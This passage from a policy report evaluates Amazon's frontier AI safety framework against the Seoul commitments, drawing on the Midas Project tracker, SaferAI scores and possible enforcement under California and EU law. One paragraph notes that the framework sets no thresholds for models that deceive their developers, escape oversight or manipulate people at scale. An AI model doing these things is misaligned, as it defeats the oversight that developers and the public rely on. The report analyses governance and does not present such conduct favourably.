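The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, launched its Seoul Tracker in February 2025, when the companies' frameworks were due. The tracker graded the sixteen original signatories on five components of the pledge. Anthropic earned the highest grade, a B-, and six companies earned an F (The Midas Project, 2025). Ten of the sixteen fell short on at least one component. The group also found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete.

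ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) states that the tracker found six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. A company could therefore meet every component and still get no more than a B-, so the grades must reflect how good a policy is as well as whether it exists.

Neither the announcement nor ITU's summary includes Amazon's grade or any comment on how the tracker treated Commitment IV. Amazon had at least published a framework, which eight of the twenty eventual signatories still had not done by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). That isn't enough to work out Amazon's grade.

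The grades deserve some caution anyway. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's executive director, built the tracker and asked readers of the forum LessWrong not to take the grades too seriously. He called the tracker "one opinionated take" on the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented. The Midas Project also publicly presses companies to change course, so it is not a neutral examiner. Johnston concluded that the policies differed mostly in how vague companies managed to be while claiming to manage risks.

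### A score of 18%

SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, has examined Amazon's framework in much more detail. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Amazon scored 18%, equal to the median.

A score of 18% is less bad here than it would be in an exam, because the benchmark is deliberately set well above current practice. A company that copied the best part of every competitor's framework would still score only 51%. The table compares Amazon with the median and with Anthropic, which scored highest.

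| Part of the assessment | Amazon | Median | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 11% | 16% | 26% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 16% | 17% | 21% |
| Treating risks | 23% | 21% | 41% |
| Governance | 22% | 20% | 49% |
| Overall | 18% | 18% | 34% |

Amazon scored 74% on security, the highest of the twelve. Its framework describes its protections over nearly three pages and names the encryption standards it uses. Amazon also earned credit for using formal methods, a kind of mathematical proof, to verify some of these protections. However, Amazon has no process for an outsider to confirm that the security is good enough for a dangerous model. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had such a process, and theirs were limited.

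Amazon scored 75% for its go/no-go protocol, tied with five other companies for the highest score. Stelling and colleagues credited all six with clear criteria for when a model may proceed to deployment, including who decides. This looks generous to Amazon, whose framework doesn't specify who makes the final decision. The criterion also covers decisions about development, for which Amazon has no protocol.

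The weaknesses are mostly in how Amazon defines danger. Amazon has one threshold per field and scored 25% for its thresholds, while companies with several levels of dangerous ability, each with its own response, scored 50%. An intermediate level would be especially useful for automated AI research, where Amazon's only threshold is full automation.

Amazon scored 7% on setting a risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. SaferAI gives the example of a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage. No company scored above 22%. But a stated tolerance would have given some meaning to Amazon's promise of "appropriate" safeguards.

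The framework also leaves out some dangers. It sets a threshold for automated AI research, which Stelling and colleagues treat as one form of loss of control. It sets none for models that deceive their developers, try to escape their oversight, or manipulate people on a large scale, so Amazon's promise to stop can't apply to those dangers. Amazon scored zero for explaining what it had excluded. It may have good reasons, such as doubts about whether anyone can test for these abilities reliably, but it hasn't given them.

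### How did Amazon do on the promise to stop?

One of the 65 criteria is whether a company has a policy to pause development if its safeguards fall short. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored highest, at 50% each. The other eight companies, including Amazon, scored 25% or less. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve lacked a clear, binding commitment to halt development.

SaferAI's test is also looser than Commitment IV. SaferAI says a good framework commits a company to pausing "development or deployment" until the safeguards are sufficient, so a company can earn some credit by pausing deployment alone. Amazon's Seoul pledge covers both development and deployment, so a framework could meet SaferAI's standard in full and still fall short of the pledge.

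The overall score barely reflects this promise, because the criterion makes up only about 3% of the total under SaferAI's weights. If Amazon had copied OpenAI's commitment to halt development and received the same mark for it, its overall score would have risen by less than two points. A reader who cares mainly about the Seoul pledge can ignore the ranking and look at this criterion instead.

METR's review gives no scores, but its findings are similar, since it doesn't list Amazon among the companies with conditions for halting development. METR isn't a complete outsider, because it gave feedback on the framework and worked on the Nova tests. Its classification on this point is unfavourable to Amazon, even though that relationship might be expected to make it more lenient, and anyone can check the classification against the framework's eight pages. SaferAI has a comparable tie to G42, whose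 framework it helped to write and then ranked third.

### Did other companies promise more?

Other companies did put such promises in writing, at least in 2025, so it is hard to argue that no company reasonably could. But even the best of these promises had gaps. OpenAI promised to halt development but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. Meta promised to stop only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a competitor's equally dangerous model could release Meta from its promise. xAI wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models, but used weaker language about deployment.

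Companies have since dropped or weakened several of these promises. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally when it issued the third version of its policy, and it published a long explanation. In July, according to Axios, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) described the wider retreat by leading companies as "moving the goalposts". The index doesn't cover G42 or Microsoft, whose policies also provided for a pause in development, so it offers no evidence that either has changed its position.

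This history helps Amazon a little. Its wording now looks less unusual, and because it never wrote the stronger promise into its framework, it has not had to remove it. But the promise was probably easier for Amazon to make than for the leading companies, because a company whose models trail the most advanced ones is less likely to have to stop soon. Stelling and colleagues similarly suggest that companies outside the leading group may find ambitious documents easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

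### Documents and conduct

SaferAI scored only the frameworks, so it gave Amazon no credit for the Nova evaluations. Amazon may also have unpublished internal rules about stopping a training run. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company with strong practices and a thin document could score worse than one with weak practices and a detailed document. They still take a low score as a bad sign, because they chose practices they think a company should document publicly.

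A good document can also make a company look better than it is. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report those results. Amazon's high security score has the same limitation, because it is based on Amazon's description of its security and not on an attempt to break in.

The marks are also partly subjective. SaferAI's results table gives Amazon 25% for numerical thresholds, and no company scored higher, although Amazon has never published a test score that would count as crossing a threshold. A stricter marker might have given it less. Amazon does not appear to have replied publicly to either the tracker or the SaferAI study.

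### What could California enforce?

The Seoul commitments have no penalties, so enforcement has to come from another law. California's Senate Bill 53 is the most direct route because it gives a company's own framework legal force. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

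It isn't certain that the law covers Amazon. As enacted, it applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it requires those with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework. Amazon easily exceeds the revenue threshold, but it is less clear whether it has trained a model that large.

Suppose the law does apply, and a model has crossed the weapons threshold and its safeguards have failed. If Amazon launched the model, it would break its framework, and California could seek a fine. But Amazon could keep the model private and continue training it without breaking the framework. That would break Commitment IV, but California would have no violation to punish.

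California might try to get around this by citing the framework's opening, where Amazon describes the document as consistent with its endorsement of the Seoul commitments. That seems a weak basis for a fine, because a general statement of consistency is not obviously a promise to carry out each commitment, and a court would have to read into the framework words that Amazon left out.

The law could do more about internal use. The February 2025 framework probably doesn't restrict how Amazon's own staff use a dangerous model, so if the law covers internal use, Amazon would have to address it somewhere. It could do so in a separate document, as Anthropic did in December 2025 when it published a compliance framework alongside its existing safety policy. But a rule on internal use wouldn't stop Amazon from training the model further.

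The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. If Amazon added a sentence about halting development, it could be fined for breaking that promise, but not for leaving it out. Stelling and colleagues reply that a framework is supposed to hold companies accountable in this way. That is a fair answer from the public's point of view, but it is unlikely to persuade a company's lawyers. The fine is also small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so a company that had already decided to continue might just pay it.

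### What could the European Union enforce?

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks of serious harm on a large scale. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which Amazon has done, and supplying a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's, so the Act is more likely than California's law to cover Amazon's largest models.

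Unlike Amazon's framework, the code deals with development directly. Signatories agree to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. This is close to the middle sentence of Commitment IV and is backed by a law.

METR (2025) compares the code with Senate Bill 53 and interprets the code as requiring a framework to describe how the company will carry out its commitments on assessing and reducing risk. If that is right, Amazon should have to explain to the AI Office how it would decide whether to continue developing a risky model. The explanation might be in a document that the public hasn't seen, so the gap in the February 2025 framework doesn't prove that Amazon hasn't provided one.

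The code also calls for a "state-of-the-art" framework, which METR takes to mean that companies should meet or exceed best practice. In 2025 the AI Office could have argued that best practice included a promise to halt development, since several leading companies had made one. That argument is harder to make now that some of them have backed away, so a retreat from voluntary promises can also lower the legal standard.

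The European route also has limits. Amazon would decide what level of risk was acceptable, though the AI Office could question its reasoning. The code is voluntary, and a company may leave it and show in another way that it complies with the Act. More importantly, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission could argue that the duties on systemic risk cover a model's whole life, including its training. Amazon could answer that the law doesn't cover a model it never released, which is the case where the missing promise matters most.

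If the Commission won that argument, it could impose a much larger penalty than California could. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which for Amazon would be many billions of dollars. But the fine would be for breaching the Act, not for breaking the Seoul pledge.

### Pressure without a law

The remaining source of pressure is reputation. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or their dealings with regulators. Johnston was less hopeful after building the tracker. He saw little "urgency or rigor" in what companies had published, although the theory was that they would compete to have the best safety policy.

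Amazon also gets less of this attention than its competitors. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in its summer 2026 index, including Mistral and DeepSeek, but not Amazon. Journalists covering the retreat from promises to pause therefore had no grade for Amazon to report.

Outside critics would struggle to detect a breach, because Amazon has tied publication of its tests to model launches. If it kept training a model that it should have stopped, only its own staff and perhaps the outside testers it had hired would be in a position to know.
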